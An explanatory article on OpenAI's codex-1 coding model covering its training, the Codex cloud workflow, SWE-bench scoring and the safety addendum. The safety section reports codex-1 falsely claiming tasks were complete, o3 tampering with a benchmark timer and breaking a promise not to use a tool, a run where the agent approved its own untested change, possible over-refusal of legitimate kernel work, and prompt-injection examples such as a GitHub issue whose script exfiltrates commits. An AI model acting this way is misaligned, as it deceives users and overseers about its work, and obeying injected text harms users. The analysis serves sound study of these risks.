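# OpenAI's codex-1: the model behind the 2025 Codex cloud coding agent

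## What codex-1 was and how it carried out a coding task

codex-1 was an artificial intelligence model for software engineering that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 16 May 2025. OpenAI made it by giving further training to o3, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. codex-1 ran Codex, an agent inside ChatGPT. A user described a piece of programming work, and the agent did it alone in OpenAI's cloud, on a copy of the user's code, and some minutes later returned a set of proposed changes.

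OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Codex* (2025), described Codex as a "research preview" open at first to subscribers on ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. (TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’* (2025) uses the Business plan's earlier name, Team.) They paid nothing extra for the first weeks, after which OpenAI planned to cap usage and sell more on demand. Pro cost $200 a month. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got access on 3 June.

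The name "Codex" caused confusion from the first day. In *OpenAI Codex*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) counted four OpenAI products that used it. The oldest was a 2021 model that completed lines of code and powered the original GitHub Copilot. Codex CLI, released in April 2025, is an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal (a text window for typing commands) on the user's own computer. On the same day as codex-1, OpenAI released codex-mini-latest, which it described both as "a smaller version of codex-1" and as a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model than o3. OpenAI designed it for quick questions and edits in Codex CLI, but developers could also call it from their own programs for $1.50 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $6 per million output tokens. The launch post lists no per-token price for codex-1, which OpenAI offered only through the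 cloud agent in ChatGPT. A 2025 review of "Codex" may therefore concern a product that did not run on codex-1.

### Why OpenAI trained o3 further

o3 could already write working code. Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train codex-1, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, a podcast interview, that OpenAI's reasoning models beat almost everyone at the company in programming contests. They were much less good at code that a professional team would merge, that is, accept into its shared project. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, made the same point in a launch-day interview, Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex*. He took as his example SWE-bench, a benchmark that scores fixes for real bugs by running tests on them. Many of the fixes that pass, he said, are not ones a developer would merge, because the code works but does not match the style of the code around it. Both men were describing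 their own product, and neither gave a figure for how often reviewers would have turned o3's work away.

OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Wang described codex-1 as o3 with more of this training. The tasks were real coding jobs. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety report released with codex-1, the training was meant to make the model write code close to human style and to what people prefer in a pull request, follow instructions exactly, and run tests repeatedly until they pass. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other people review before it enters a project.

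Embiricos told Latent Space that OpenAI graded the model on following instructions and on inferring a project's style from the existing code, so that the user need not spell it out. He said OpenAI also trained the model to write pull request descriptions. It aimed for short ones, with titles in the project's usual format, because a long account of the model's reasoning makes a change harder to review. The model had to state whether each test passed and cite the part of the log that showed the result. OpenAI also penalised reports that did not match what the model had done.

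Wang told Sequoia Capital that building realistic training environments for the model was one of the big challenges. Real software projects differ widely in how a developer installs and runs them, and plenty have no automated tests. He and Embiricos considered using the code of Embiricos's former startup as a training environment, but it had no unit tests (small tests of single parts of a program), which the agent uses to check its own work. So the team had to generate realistic environments. It ran them on the same system of containers that later served customers. A container is an isolated, temporary computing environment that holds a copy of the code and the tools to run it. Codex-1 therefore worked in the same kind of container in the product as in training, though a customer's project could still differ from the ones it had practised on.

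OpenAI published almost no figures about codex-1's training. Neither the launch post nor the addendum gives the number of training tasks, the projects they came from or the computing power used. OpenAI also did not explain who or what graded a subjective quality like style, which could have been people, another model or a fixed set of rules. Outsiders know what the company was aiming for, but they cannot work out how much training produced each of the model's habits.

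### One task from prompt to pull request

To show the effect of the training, OpenAI gave codex-1 and o3 the same request and showed their answers side by side. OpenAI chose this single example itself, so it illustrates the claim that codex-1 wrote "cleaner patches" but is weak evidence for it. It is still a good example of a coding task.

The request concerned a bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy lets a user join small mathematical models into a compound one, and its function `separability_matrix` works out which outputs of the compound depend on which inputs. The bug report joined three models. One is a sky projection with two inputs and two outputs, which really do mix. The other two are straight lines that have nothing to do with each other. With all three written in a row, the function gave the right answer. When the reporter first bundled the two lines into one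 compound model and then joined that bundle to the projection, the two lines suddenly appeared to depend on each other. With 1 for "depends" and 0 for "does not", the results were:

```
in a row       lines bundled first
1 1 0 0        1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0        1 1 0 0
0 0 1 0        0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1        0 0 1 1
```

The bundling doesn't change the mathematics, so the two matrices should be identical. OpenAI's prompt was this report plus a few lines giving the folder with the code and requiring a complete fix.

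A user entered such a request in the Codex page of ChatGPT, selected a code repository (the store of a project's files and their history) and pressed "Ask" for a question or "Code" for a change. Embiricos told Latent Space that OpenAI left this choice to the user because the system started a different container for each option before the model was involved. Ask quickly made a read-only copy of the repository, as Willison noted, while Code set up a full environment where the agent could run the program. Fixing the astropy bug required Code. For bigger jobs, Wang suggested using Ask first to get a plan, then handing over the work once the plan looked right.

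Next, in the setup phase, the system copied the repository into the container and ran a setup script the user had written, mostly to install software the project depended on. OpenAI published the build instructions for its standard container as codex-universal, so users could see what was already in it. The container had internet access only during setup, a restriction that OpenAI relaxed in June. After the system cut the connection, the agent phase began with codex-1 in control.

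codex-1 worked through a terminal, much as a programmer would. It searched the files with ordinary command-line tools, edited them, and ran tests, linters (programs that check style) and type checkers (programs that catch mismatched kinds of data). OpenAI imposed no separate planning stage. Josh Ma, an engineer on the team, argued in the Latent Space interview that a fixed stage would waste time on easy tasks and would not help when a plan had to change halfway, so the team preferred to train the model to decide for itself. Bug reports suited this way of working. The astropy report contains short pieces of code that trigger the fault, which gave the agent something to run before and after a fix, and Wang named bug fixing as one of the areas where Codex did best for exactly this reason.

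Codex had to be able to run a project's tests to check its work properly. One of the podcast's hosts had tried it on a Ruby project minutes before the recording. The agent could not work out how to start the project's testing tool, so it only checked that the file was valid Ruby and approved its own change.

When codex-1 finished a task, it committed its changes, recording them in the version history of the container's copy of the project. It then wrote a summary that cited lines in the project's files and lines of terminal output, such as test results. The user also received a full log and a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. The user could then ask for revisions, turn the diff into a pull request on GitHub or copy it to a local machine. Until the user did one of these things, the commit existed only in the container, so the user could reject the work by leaving it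 there.

OpenAI's staff rejected a lot of Codex's output. Embiricos told Sequoia Capital that on the night before the launch, an engineer had Codex try four separate times to fix an animation bug that had held the team up for hours. Three attempts failed and the fourth worked. The launch limit, which Ma put at about 60 tasks an hour, encouraged repeated attempts like these. They also left users with more code to read, and OpenAI told them to check all of it by hand before running or merging it.

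### The system message and AGENTS.md

OpenAI published codex-1's system message, the instructions the model received before every request. Much of it concerns Git, the program that most projects use to track versions. codex-1 was not to create new branches (parallel lines of development) or alter existing commits. It had to commit its changes and leave nothing uncommitted. If a project's automatic pre-commit checks failed, it had to fix the problem and try again. The message also includes the line "Only committed code will be evaluated", which fits a graded training exercise at least as well as a product.

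A longer part covers AGENTS.md, a text file in which a project's developers can leave instructions for coding agents, such as how the code is organised, which conventions to follow and how to run the tests. A project may have several of these files, each applying to its own folder and everything below it. codex-1 had to follow every file that covered any code it changed. If two files conflicted, the more deeply nested one took precedence, and an instruction in the user's prompt overrode both. For example, if the AGENTS.md files in astropy's top folder and its modelling folder specified different comment styles, a fix to `separability_matrix` would follow the modelling folder's style unless the user requested another.

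The strictest rule required codex-1 to run every verification program listed in an AGENTS.md file after its last change and make its best effort to get them all to pass, even if it had only edited documentation. A user in a hurry could waive the rule in the prompt, and OpenAI gave this as an example of why it had published the system message.

These rules were written instructions with no technical enforcement, and OpenAI relied on training to make codex-1 follow them. Ma recalled that when he wanted to correct the model's misuse of a tool by adding a line to the prompt, the researchers objected and said they would teach the model instead. Training also taught codex-1 to look for AGENTS.md files, which it did with the same terminal commands it used for any other file.

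The team considered putting these instructions in the README, the file that introduces a project to human readers, or in a file with Codex in its name. Embiricos said that agents and human contributors need to know different things, and that developers should not have to write a new file for every company's agent, so OpenAI chose a name without a brand. As an example of the difference, Ma said that a newcomer to a project wants its code style conventions written down, whereas codex-1 could pick them up from the code.

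### Limits at launch and the switch to GPT-5-Codex

A task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes. Ma, who had checked the code, told Latent Space that the hard cutoff was one hour, and Embiricos said the average was well below 30 minutes. Wang told Sequoia Capital that codex-1 would occasionally work for half an hour and then reply that it did not have enough time for the job.

The agent could not take images as input, which made it awkward for work on a website's appearance. The user could watch the log in real time but could not correct the agent while it worked, so an early misunderstanding might ruin the whole run. Ma said the team had deliberately aimed first for a fully independent agent that completed a task in one attempt. OpenAI conceded that delegating a task to the agent took longer than editing code interactively with a model.

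codex-1 had a short life. On 15 September 2025, with OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the company made GPT-5-Codex the default model for cloud tasks. By then the cloud agent accepted images and could find and run a project's setup scripts without help, and OpenAI had cut the median completion time by 90% by keeping prepared containers ready for reuse.

Codex-1 may not have handled cloud tasks right up to that day. VentureBeat reported that Codex had already been running on GPT-5, OpenAI's general-purpose model, for about a month, but did not specify whether this included the cloud agent or only the tools on developers' own machines. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) called codex-1 the "predecessor" of GPT-5-Codex and described the training of both in nearly the same words. That makes a direct switch from codex-1 to GPT-5-Codex in September the likelier reading,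 although "predecessor" could also just mean OpenAI's previous coding model. In late 2026, Codex offers GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. Cloud tasks, however, run on a default model that OpenAI selects and users cannot change, according to a reply to jaydev.patil in *Unable to do Model Selection in Codex*.

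## How to read the SWE-bench scores

OpenAI's main figures for codex-1 came from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. codex-1 solved 72.1% of the tasks it tried, slightly more than o3. The lead is small, so the details of the test matter when comparing the two models.

### How the benchmark scores a fix

Each task is based on a resolved issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The pull request that resolved the issue supplies a reference solution and the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

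Two sets of tests decide the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the human fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

For the astropy bug, a fail-to-pass test would compute the matrix with the two lines bundled first and check that it matches the matrix for the three models in a row. Pass-to-pass tests would check that other compound models still gave the same results as before.

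The "Verified" in the name refers to a screening that OpenAI organised because many tasks in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, were unfair. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to exclude it. The screening excluded 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew its 500 from the rest. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI built the benchmark partly to track the risks of autonomous models, and its safety addendum on codex-1 also used it for that purpose.

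### OpenAI's figures and the conditions behind them

OpenAI published codex-1's scores in a chart. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described them in text in *Your Robot Dev Team*. In the table, pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, and pass@8 is the share it solves at least once in eight attempts.

| Model | Reasoning effort | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@8 | OpenAI's internal tasks |
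|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | medium | 72.1% | 83.8% | 75% |
| o3 | high | 69.7% | 83.6% | 70% |
| o4-mini | high | – | – | 67% |

Reasoning effort sets how long a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI tested codex-1 at medium effort, the setting customers got, with a limit of 192,000 tokens of text at a time. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) lists high effort and a 256,000-token limit for o3, though the larger limit changed o3's score by less than 1%. OpenAI had found that o3 did better the longer it thought, so codex-1's lead over o3 might have been wider at equal effort.

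OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on its systems. On the remaining 477, the pass@1 gap of 2.4 points equals about 11 tasks, and the pass@8 gap of 0.2 points equals about one. On the full 500, codex-1's score would have been between about 68.8%, if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, and about 73.4%, if it had passed them all.

Neither extreme is likely. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons, and calculates in *SWE-bench Verified* that this would move GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI later named its 23 omitted tasks in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025); seven are from the plotting library matplotlib. In September 2025, in the post announcing codex-1's replacement, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and now reported results on all 500 tasks.

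Chance matters more than the missing tasks. If the 477 tasks are a sample of the bugs a model might meet, the standard error of codex-1's score is

```
√(0.721 × 0.279 / 477) ≈ 0.021, or about 2 points
```

If codex-1 and o3 had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 2.9 points, more than the gap itself. Because they were tested on the same tasks, only those that one model solved and the other failed affect the gap. If there were 32 such tasks, a lead of 11 would be about two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously, but if there were 80, it would be little more than one. OpenAI published only the totals, so outsiders cannot tell which number is closer.

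o3's own score gives a feel for the noise. In the Codex chart it was 69.7%, and in OpenAI's GPT-5 post three months later it was 69.1%, also on 477 tasks. That is a difference of about three tasks with no change of model that OpenAI mentioned.

### Why pass@8 flatters the agent

To compute pass@8, OpenAI counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts passed the hidden tests. A Codex user who requested eight attempts would get eight diffs but no hidden tests to identify a correct one. The user can try each version to check whether it fixes a visible fault, such as a broken animation, but may have to read all eight diffs if the fault is a subtle error in a calculation.

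Software can do part of the choosing between attempts. Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude 4* describes sampling several attempts, discarding those that broke tests already visible in the project, and using a scoring model to pick the best of the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%, without using the hidden tests. These are different models from codex-1, and Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, but the result suggests that good selection can recover a fair part of the 11.7 points between codex-1's pass@1 and pass@8.

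The two scores together also show that codex-1's failures were concentrated in a group of tasks that more attempts did not help with. It failed to solve about 77 of the 477 tasks in eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, with a 72.1% chance of success on each independent attempt, eight attempts would have solved practically all of them.

### More ability, or fewer failed attempts?

OpenAI's further training could have raised the pass@1 score by enabling codex-1 to fix bugs that o3 could not, or by making it more reliable on bugs that o3 fixed only some of the time.

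The pass@8 scores suggest that codex-1 is more consistent than o3. Given eight attempts, the two models solved almost the same number of tasks. On the tasks each model could solve at all, codex-1 succeeded in roughly 86% of attempts and o3 in roughly 83%, estimated by dividing pass@1 by pass@8. A plausible cause is that OpenAI rewarded codex-1 for running tests repeatedly until they passed, which would catch careless mistakes within a single attempt.

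Anthropic made a similar inference about its Claude Mythos 5 model in 2026. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and data tasks, the model solved 61.7% of tasks at pass@1 and 66.7% at pass@3, and Anthropic concluded from the narrow gap that the model was consistent. Anthropic also reported that the model solved 58.3% of tasks in all three attempts. That figure would be more useful than pass@8 to someone who plans to delegate a job only once, but OpenAI's launch post doesn't include an equivalent for codex-1.

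codex-1 may be more capable than o3 even though it only matched o3's pass@8. It did so at a lower effort setting, which might itself be a gain in ability. And if the unsolved tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to skill, pass@8 could not have risen, however much codex-1 had improved.

The stated aim of codex-1's training was to make its code easier to merge. SWE-bench scores can't show whether this worked, because the benchmark's tests don't check style. Developers' decisions to merge or reject the agent's pull requests are better evidence.

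OpenAI's internal benchmark might have captured some of this. codex-1's lead over o3 was larger there, at 5 points. But OpenAI described the benchmark in only one sentence, as a curated set of real software tasks from inside the company, and didn't say how many tasks it had or how they were scored. Five points could be 5 tasks out of 100 or 50 out of 1,000. Outsiders also can't tell whether codex-1 had become better at professional code in general or only at code like OpenAI's. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, raised the same objection to the internal benchmarks in later launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor, and argued that companies should publish audit records for both internal and public benchmarks.

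### The 2026 audit

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is based on an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had material flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable programmer.

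The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. For example, one task from pylint, a Python style checker, is to make better use of type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't cover. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

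Removing about 82 tasks (59.4% of 138) from the 500 leaves 418, or 83.6%. That equals o3's pass@8 score and is within 0.2 percentage points of codex-1's. The match may suggest, but does not establish, that both models had solved every solvable task. If they had, pass@8 could not have shown any gain in ability.

The match is suggestive, but it is partly a coincidence because the percentages have different denominators. The 83.6% is a share of 500 tasks, while the pass@8 scores are shares of 477. Depending on how many of the 82 flawed tasks were among the 23 that OpenAI left out, the share of sound tasks in the 477 could be anywhere from 82.8% to 87.6%. OpenAI also chose to audit tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so some overlap between flawed tasks and o3's failures was to be expected, though o3 may have solved some of the flawed tasks occasionally. A list of the flawed tasks would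 help settle this, but, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its task-by-task labels.

Later models scored well above 83.6%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 on all 500 tasks. OpenAI's reviewers had found 82 of those tasks flawed, so even if the model solved all 418 others, it must also have passed about 60 of the flawed ones. A model can do that by guessing what the tests check for, or by having seen the answer.

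OpenAI found evidence that models remembered some of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns per task to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce reference fixes or exact wording from some tasks.

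OpenAI did not report running this check on codex-1. The tasks come from public projects, and OpenAI itself had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably been exposed to some of them. Such exposure is a bigger problem for reading 72.1% as the share of unfamiliar bugs codex-1 could fix than for comparing codex-1 with o3. Codex-1 was built on o3, so anything o3 had memorised would tend to raise both scores.

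### Against its rivals, and after

OpenAI had reported a score similar to codex-1's five months earlier, when it announced o3 in December 2024. OpenAI's paper on another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, gave o3's score as 72%, according to a quotation in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI releases new coding benchmark SWE-Lancer showing 3.5 Sonnet beating o1*. The version of o3 released to customers in April 2025 scored lower.

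| Model | Date | pass@1 | Tasks counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, as announced | December 2024 | 72% | not given |
| o3, as released | April 2025 | 69.1% | 477 |
| codex-1 | May 2025 | 72.1% | 477 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72.5% | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.7% | 500 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9% | 477 |

Codex-1 could have scored anywhere from 68.8% to 73.4% on the full set. Both Claude scores fall inside that range, so the figures do not show that either company was ahead in May 2025. Anthropic noted that OpenAI's scores covered only 477 tasks. The companies also gave their models different tools and instructions, which can change a score by more than the half point or so that separates these results.

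By late 2026, SWE-bench Verified had lost most of its standing. Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of its tasks were faulty, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The comparison table in Cognition's November 2026 coding-model announcement, *Introducing SWE-2.1*, includes five newer benchmarks but not SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-bench Pro either, the set of longer tasks it proposed as a replacement in February 2026. The day after that proposal, a contributor to the forum LessWrong published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 of its tasks that found many tests barely checked the feature in question. OpenAI's own audit, which Ganhotra dates to July, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It named no successor, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI finds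 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, and called instead for benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) comes closer to testing what OpenAI wanted from codex-1. It uses 100 change requests that working engineers wrote for the test, and its grading rules include faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The seven models compared did not include codex-1, which had stopped being the default more than a year earlier.

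## What the safety addendum tested and how the sandbox limited harm

In the eight-page safety addendum it released with codex-1, OpenAI named four risks specific to Codex. A user might ask Codex for something harmful, such as malicious software. Codex might also write faulty code, claim to have finished a task that it had not finished, or obey hostile instructions hidden in the files it read. OpenAI reported scores for every risk except faulty code. In September 2025, it published results from two of the same tests for codex-1's successor, GPT-5-Codex.

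| Share of test cases in which the model ... | codex-1 | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| refused to help with malware (generated cases) | 0.97 | – |
| refused to help with malware (experts' cases) | 0.98 | 1 |
| admitted that it could not complete a task | 0.85 | – |
| ignored a hidden hostile instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On OpenAI's general tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, codex-1 matched o3 in seven of 13 categories and scored slightly lower in the other six. The widest gap was on one kind of personal data, where codex-1 scored 0.96 and o3 scored 1. On StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), codex-1 scored 0.98 and o3 scored 0.97.

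### Harmful requests and coding mistakes

OpenAI had already trained its models to refuse coding jobs such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. For codex-1, it wrote a more detailed policy on malware and generated related training examples from prompts, pieces of code and container set-ups. The model was meant to refuse some high-risk requests outright and answer others only with background or defensive material. It was also meant to keep helping with legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as programming the kernel, the core of an operating system.

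The scores of 0.97 and 0.98 measure only refusals, so a model that refused everyone who mentioned security would score a perfect 1. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) also reports a test for unnecessary refusals, in which o3 complied with 84% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The codex-1 addendum has no such figure, so a kernel programmer could not use it to tell how often Codex would refuse legitimate work. It also gives no malware score for o3, so the effect of the new training is unknown.

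OpenAI added two automated monitors, one for malware requests and one for any task that broke its policies. The container's lack of internet access also stopped codex-1 from carrying out attacks itself, such as by flooding a website with traffic. It could still have written an attack program for a user to run elsewhere, and OpenAI had only the refusals and the monitors to prevent that.

The sandbox limits the harm from only some coding mistakes. OpenAI pointed out that an agent with internet access might accidentally wipe a remote database, and that an agent on a user's own computer might delete files or disrupt its settings. Isolation prevents both, but it doesn't prevent ordinary bugs or security holes in the code codex-1 produces. For those, OpenAI relied on the user to read the diff and the log. The addendum doesn't estimate how often codex-1 wrote insecure code.

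### False claims of completion

In early testing, OpenAI found that Codex often claimed success on extremely difficult or impossible tasks. For example, when asked to modify code that did not exist, it would report the job as done. A user who believed the report might release software without the change.

OpenAI responded by training codex-1 in faulty containers, which it made by altering real project environments and generating artificial ones. Some lacked a file that the task depended on, and others held a different repository from the one the request assumed. During reinforcement learning, codex-1 earned rewards for correctly pointing out missing resources, limits of its environment and things it was unsure of, in addition to the penalties for inaccurate reports.

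Deleting the file that contains `separability_matrix` and leaving the request unchanged would turn the astropy bug into such a case. A good answer would state that the function is missing, instead of inventing a replacement and claiming that the bug was fixed.

OpenAI measured progress on generated cases of the same general kind. The share in which the agent correctly said it could not complete the task rose from 15% before the training to 85% after it. OpenAI did not give the size of the test set, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance even if the set was small. OpenAI also did not say whether the "before" figure came from o3 itself or an early version of codex-1.

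Every case in the test was synthetic, so the 0.85 score does not measure the rate of false claims in ordinary work. That rate depends on how often users send impossible tasks, which OpenAI did not publish. Suppose 2% of a user's tasks were impossible in the ways OpenAI tested. At a score of 0.15, about 17 tasks in 1,000 would end without a proper admission of failure, compared with about 3 in 1,000 at 0.85. A user with badly configured containers might send ten times as many impossible tasks, which would raise the number at 0.85 to about 30 in 1,000.

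The test may also overstate how well the model performs. OpenAI trained codex-1 on missing files and mismatched repositories, then tested it on unexpected states of the container or the code. The score is therefore weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, such as a bug that codex-1 could in principle fix but did not understand. OpenAI also did not report how often the trained model gave up on tasks it could have done, which is the obvious risk of this kind of training.

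A deeper objection is that OpenAI's training should never have rewarded false claims of success. A model is unlikely to learn to make them unless they were rewarded somewhere, perhaps because a grader accepted a result without checking it properly. New environments that reward honesty don't remove what the model already learned. It may learn to report failure in situations that resemble those environments and keep claiming success falsely wherever the claim still goes undetected. On this view, OpenAI should have found every training task that could reward a false claim and corrected the grading, because the habit is hard to remove once a model has it.

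METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, detected o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of its task attempts, according to OpenAI's summary. One exercise required o3 to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, it instead tampered with the scoring program, for example by making the timer record an implausibly short time. If o3 could fool a scoring program built by specialists, it could probably also fool some of the graders in OpenAI's much larger training runs. The penalties for mismatched reports were a partial remedy, but OpenAI did not explain what had caused the false claims.

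Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the source either. *Why do models task game*, a later study of many models, found that the reasoning before a misleading report often contains no plan to deceive. Typically it contains only a note that the model will now summarise its work. The study leaves open whether this reflects an intention to deceive or a rule of thumb that happens to produce false statements. It also found that models that cheat more on agent tasks tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. This is consistent with a general tendency to bluff, but the researchers called the evidence weak.

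o3 had also shown that it could say one thing and do another. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, offered it administrator rights on condition that it promised not to use a certain tool. o3 promised, and then used the tool when this helped with its task. Apollo gives models a goal and pushes them hard to pursue it, so its results don't show how often this happened in normal use. They do suggest that codex-1's false reports had a precedent in the model it came from.

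OpenAI said it expected continuous improvement on false claims. Its September addendum on GPT-5-Codex reports no test for them, so there is no published figure to compare with codex-1's 0.85.

### Prompt injection and the isolated container

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, hoping to make it act against its user. Because codex-1 had no internet access, it could encounter such instructions only in the user's repository, outside software the project depended on, or something else the user had put into the container. OpenAI listed the possible results as stolen code, deleted data, and harmful changes such as a backdoor (a hidden way into a program).

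OpenAI trained codex-1 to ignore these attacks, partly by teaching it to rank instructions by source. But codex-1 had to obey AGENTS.md files, so it could not ignore every instruction in a repository and had to distinguish a project's real rules from an attacker's imitations.

Some attacks in OpenAI's test were meant to make codex-1 abandon its task. Others were instructions to do something specific later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. codex-1 ignored 98% of the attacks. OpenAI did not publish the number of attacks. The examples it described are fairly crude; a competent attacker would ask for something that looked like part of the task.

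Even taken at face value, 0.98 is not much protection against a persistent attacker. If codex-1 met 50 injections and each had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be

```
1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or about 64%
```

Raising the score to 0.99 would still leave about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, and many private projects may never contain an injection. But the calculation shows why a company would not want to depend on the model's judgement alone.

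The container added a second layer of protection that did not depend on the model. It lost internet access when the setup phase ended, and codex-1 could open only files in the environment the user configured for the connected repository, not files on the user's own computer.

If one of the 50 injections got codex-1 to try to send the user's code to a stranger's server, the command would fail because the container has no network connection. A command to erase a remote database would fail for the same reason. If codex-1 deleted files in the container, the user would lose a temporary copy. Training lowered the chance that an injection would work, while isolation limited the damage from any that did, however cleverly it was written. For preventing code theft, isolation mattered more than the difference between 98% and 99%.

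Isolation could not keep harmful changes out of the proposed code. An injected instruction might lead codex-1 to add a backdoor along with the fix the user had requested. The backdoor would do nothing in the container, but once the user merged the diff, it would run on their company's machines with whatever access the program had there. Only the user's review could prevent this. The internet block also did not cover the setup phase, when software installed by the setup script could use the open connection.

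### Internet access from June 2025

OpenAI relaxed the rule against internet access after 18 days. From 3 June 2025, users could let codex-1 go online while it worked, so that it could install missing software, upgrade packages and run tests that needed outside resources (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to TechRepublic, the option was at first limited to Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, excluding Enterprise customers.

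The option was off by default, and users had to switch it on separately for each environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the feature, describes two further controls. One is an allowlist, which names the only domains the agent may contact. Users can start with an empty list or a preset one called "Common dependencies" and add domains to either, or they can allow all domains. The other control limits the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs normally use to fetch information. It blocks other types, such as POST, which are used to send data.

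The documentation also gives an example of an attack these controls should prevent. A user asks Codex to fix an issue on GitHub. The issue looks like an ordinary bug report and includes instructions to run a short script, but the script sends the project's most recent commit to an outside server. In May, codex-1 could not have opened the issue's web page or sent anything out, but with unrestricted internet access it could do both. Blocking POST requests would make the script fail.

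OpenAI explained the change in the September addendum. It said it had first blocked the connection as a precaution while it gathered feedback, and that users then said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves. Its example was an agent that finds halfway through a task that it needs a package the user forgot to include in the setup. OpenAI also warned of prompt injection, leaked passwords and keys, and code whose licence restricts its use. It gave no injection score for tasks with the internet switched on, so the 0.98 is weak evidence of the risk to a user who turned on the option.

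Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, thought the approach looked sensible because access was off by default and users could restrict it to chosen domains. But he worried that any of the 71 domains on the preset list might offer an unexpected way to get data out. The list includes github.com, google.com and microsoft.com, which are far larger than a single package store, and strangers can post on GitHub. He therefore endorsed OpenAI's advice to also restrict the types of request. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because even a request to fetch a page sends some information to the server.

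Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* says that a security researcher reported the preset list to OpenAI as unsafe on 10 June 2025, and that OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day.

The option to turn on internet access moved part of the responsibility for security from OpenAI to its users. Users who left it off kept the protection Codex had at its May launch. Those who allowed unrestricted access relied on codex-1's training, OpenAI's monitors and their own reading of the log, which they might not open until after data had leaked.

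### Why OpenAI rated codex-1 below High

The addendum ends with a judgement about much larger dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company checks its models for abilities that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets a "High" threshold in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model that reaches the threshold in either of the first two needs strong safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches it in self-improvement needs tighter security around the model itself.

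- **Biology and chemistry:** the model gives meaningful help to people with only basic training in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
- **Cybersecurity:** it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important weaknesses automatically.
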